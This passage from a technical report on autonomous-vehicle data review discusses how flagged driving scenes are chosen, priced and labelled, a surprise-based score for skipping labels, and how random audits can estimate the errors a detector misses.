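Specificity is the share of correct results that the monitor accepts, so rejecting everything gives a g-mean of zero. But the g-mean does not account for how many more correct results there are than errors. The example fleet's detector has a recall of 22.5 per cent and a specificity of 97.1 per cent, which gives a g-mean of 0.47. A threshold that gave 60 per cent for both would raise the g-mean to 0.60, but it would flag about 400,000 scenes, which would take more than 13,000 hours to review.

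### Benign flags worth labelling

Some flagged scenes that turn out to be benign are still worth labelling because the training data contain few like them. A car may recognise one child in a cardboard box and miss another. Waymo's retraining experiment supports labelling rare objects. Greer and Trivedi cite earlier work in which typical examples helped most when data were scarce, and atypical ones helped more once there were more data. They expect developers of automated vehicles to already have enough data for atypical examples to help more.

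A benign scene can also serve as a regression test, which checks that new software still handles what the old software handled. Replaying scenes in which earlier versions had waited correctly might have revealed the fault behind Waymo's school bus failures before the software was released.

For this purpose, a team may not need to label every object. Waymo's labellers choose three possible paths for the car and rate each from 0 to 10. They take off two points for a safety problem, a traffic violation or a late reaction, and one for needless braking or inefficient driving. Rating paths works even when the scene contains something like a flock of birds, which is hard to enclose in a box.

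Handled scenes can also be evidence of coverage. If a car handles 300 randomly chosen scenes of one kind without a failure, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on such scenes is below 1 per cent. The estimate isn't valid if reviewers pick the 300 scenes because the car handled them well.

### The price of a label

Labelling can cost far more than reviewing. In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) estimated the cost of labelling for semantic segmentation, in which people colour in the region that each object covers. They used Google Cloud's list price of $0.87 per region for each worker, or $0.85 after the first 50,000 in a month, because Hyundai, whose engineers took part in the study, kept its own costs confidential.

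Their images usually had five to ten regions. With three workers on each, an image costs about 13 to 26 dollars. They estimate that one second of video at 24 frames per second costs roughly 300 to 600 dollars.

Few teams would need to label all 24 frames, because consecutive frames are so similar. Labelling one frame per second would bring the price back to 13 to 26 dollars, but labelling one frame from each of the 28,800 flags would still have cost roughly 370,000 to 740,000 dollars.

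By 2026, software could draft many of the labels for people to check. For *nuReasoning*, Motional's offline software produced three-dimensional boxes, tracks and speeds from several frames of lidar data. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted explanations of why the car acted as it did and judged the risks of alternative actions. Before any corrections, human experts agreed with 84.69 per cent of the explanations and 76.11 per cent of the risk judgements.

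The saving depends on how long the checks take. Two experts checked each of these labels in turn. If each check took a fifth of the time it takes to write a label from scratch, and people rewrote every rejected label, the explanations would take about 55 per cent of the original time and the risk judgements about 64 per cent. Boxes and regions could give quite different figures. The 2020 list price is therefore a poor guide to what a label costs now.

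Automatic labelling may also save the least work on unusual objects. Huang and colleagues left out ambiguous cases that their experts could not resolve, and labelled positions and speeds only for objects that the software could match reliably between camera and lidar. This keeps the dataset clean, but the omitted cases may be the ones a team hoped to study by flagging novel scenes.

### Hyundai's surprise score

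Kim and colleagues wanted to save money by labelling only the images on which the network was likely to do badly. They trained a segmentation network on 16,549 images from fisheye cameras and tested it on another 2,186. They defined a pixel's surprise as the Mahalanobis distance between the network's features for that pixel and the average features of its class in the training data, with a separate covariance for each class. For new images, they used the class the network predicted. They then scored each class in an image by averaging the surprise of up to 1,000 sampled pixels. An older version of the score compared each pixel with many stored examples. The new version ranked images almost identically and was more than 200 times faster.

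The rank correlation between surprise and the overlap of predicted and true regions was −0.72 for the road surface, −0.61 for road markings, −0.56 for vehicles and −0.46 for lane lines, where −1 would mean that a more surprising image always had less overlap. It was only −0.22 for the area outside the road, which had no consistent appearance. The surprising images often showed complicated shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night, none of which is rare on the road.

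Next, they simulated leaving the least surprising images unlabelled and treating the network's output on them as correct. They could skip up to half the images, and fewer than 5 per cent of the skipped ones had an overlap below 50 per cent for vehicles, lane lines or road markings. On this basis, they claim the method can save up to 50 per cent of labelling costs.

The score was less helpful for choosing new training data. Kim and colleagues trained a network on 16,750 images from a second collection, then added more images that contained vehicles. The overlap for vehicle bodies was 0.383 before they added these images, and the table shows the overlap afterwards.

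| Images added | High surprise | Low surprise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| 3,375 | 0.425 | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| 5,025 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.442 |

Adding images always helped, but it hardly mattered which ones. Kim and colleagues cautiously suggest that surprising images are more useful when a team can add only a few. But in the first row, surprising images beat the least surprising ones by just 0.002, and they trained each network only once, so the difference could easily be chance.

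### Confident errors in the skipped images

Skipping images is reasonable if a team only wants to know the network's average quality. When Kim and colleagues skipped 40 per cent of the images, the average overlap for vehicles in those images was almost 0.9. Counting that overlap as 1 therefore overstates the average for the whole set by only about 0.04.

Skipping images is riskier for a team looking for dangerous errors. Vehicles appeared in 972 of the test images. If the team skips half of these, up to 24 of the skipped images could have a vehicle overlap below 50 per cent. The network's features looked normal in those images but its output was badly wrong, and the team would record them as correct.

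The overlap figure can also hide a missed vehicle, because it combines all the vehicles in an image. Suppose the network finds 9,500 of a nearby van's 10,000 pixels and misses a 300-pixel motorcycle. The overlap is still 92 per cent, so the image counts as a success. And if the network labels every pixel of a vehicle as road, that vehicle produces no vehicle surprise, although it might raise the surprise for the road.

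If the team uses the same kind of score for each model, the skipped scenes never enter the training data or the tests, so the next model may repeat the errors and still get good test results.

### Random audits

The remedy is to label some scenes at random, whatever their score. If a share p of unflagged scenes contains an error, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n scenes is

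1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate p is 0.1 per cent, reviewers must check 2,995 scenes, or about 3,000, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Checking 3,000 scenes at two minutes each takes 100 hours. If the reviewers find no errors, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only four in five, they need to check about 3,740 scenes for the same confidence.

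The cars have to save unflagged scenes at random during the drive, because a team can't sample recordings it never received. In the example fleet, keeping one unflagged scene in 320 would be enough. Annotators should also label the scenes before seeing the model's output, since a confident wrong label is easy to accept. At 2020 prices, fully segmenting one image from each of 3,000 scenes would have cost about $39,000 to $78,000.

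Auditing a random sample of unflagged scenes can be a better use of time than lowering the threshold. In the example fleet, the extra flags on familiar scenes take 33 hours of review per error found. The audit takes about 32, and it also gives an unbiased estimate of how many errors the detector misses. To get that estimate within about 20 per cent of the true rate, however, the team would need to find nearly 100 errors, which would take about 3,100 hours.

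Missed hazards are much rarer, so reviewers would need to check about 57,000 scenes to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This would take about 1,900 hours, twice the time needed to review every flag.

The team can reduce review time by sampling more heavily from scenes where errors are likely to matter. Suppose half of the errors occur in the tenth of scenes where a pedestrian is close to the car's path. The error rate there is then 0.5 per cent, so reviewing about 600 of these scenes, which takes 20 hours, gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. The team still needs a smaller sample from the other scenes, in case its assumption about where the errors occur is wrong.

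The same method can check the sorting software. If 1 per cent of the flags the software closes should have stayed open, a random sample of 300 closed flags has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these mistakes. Reviewing the sample takes ten hours.
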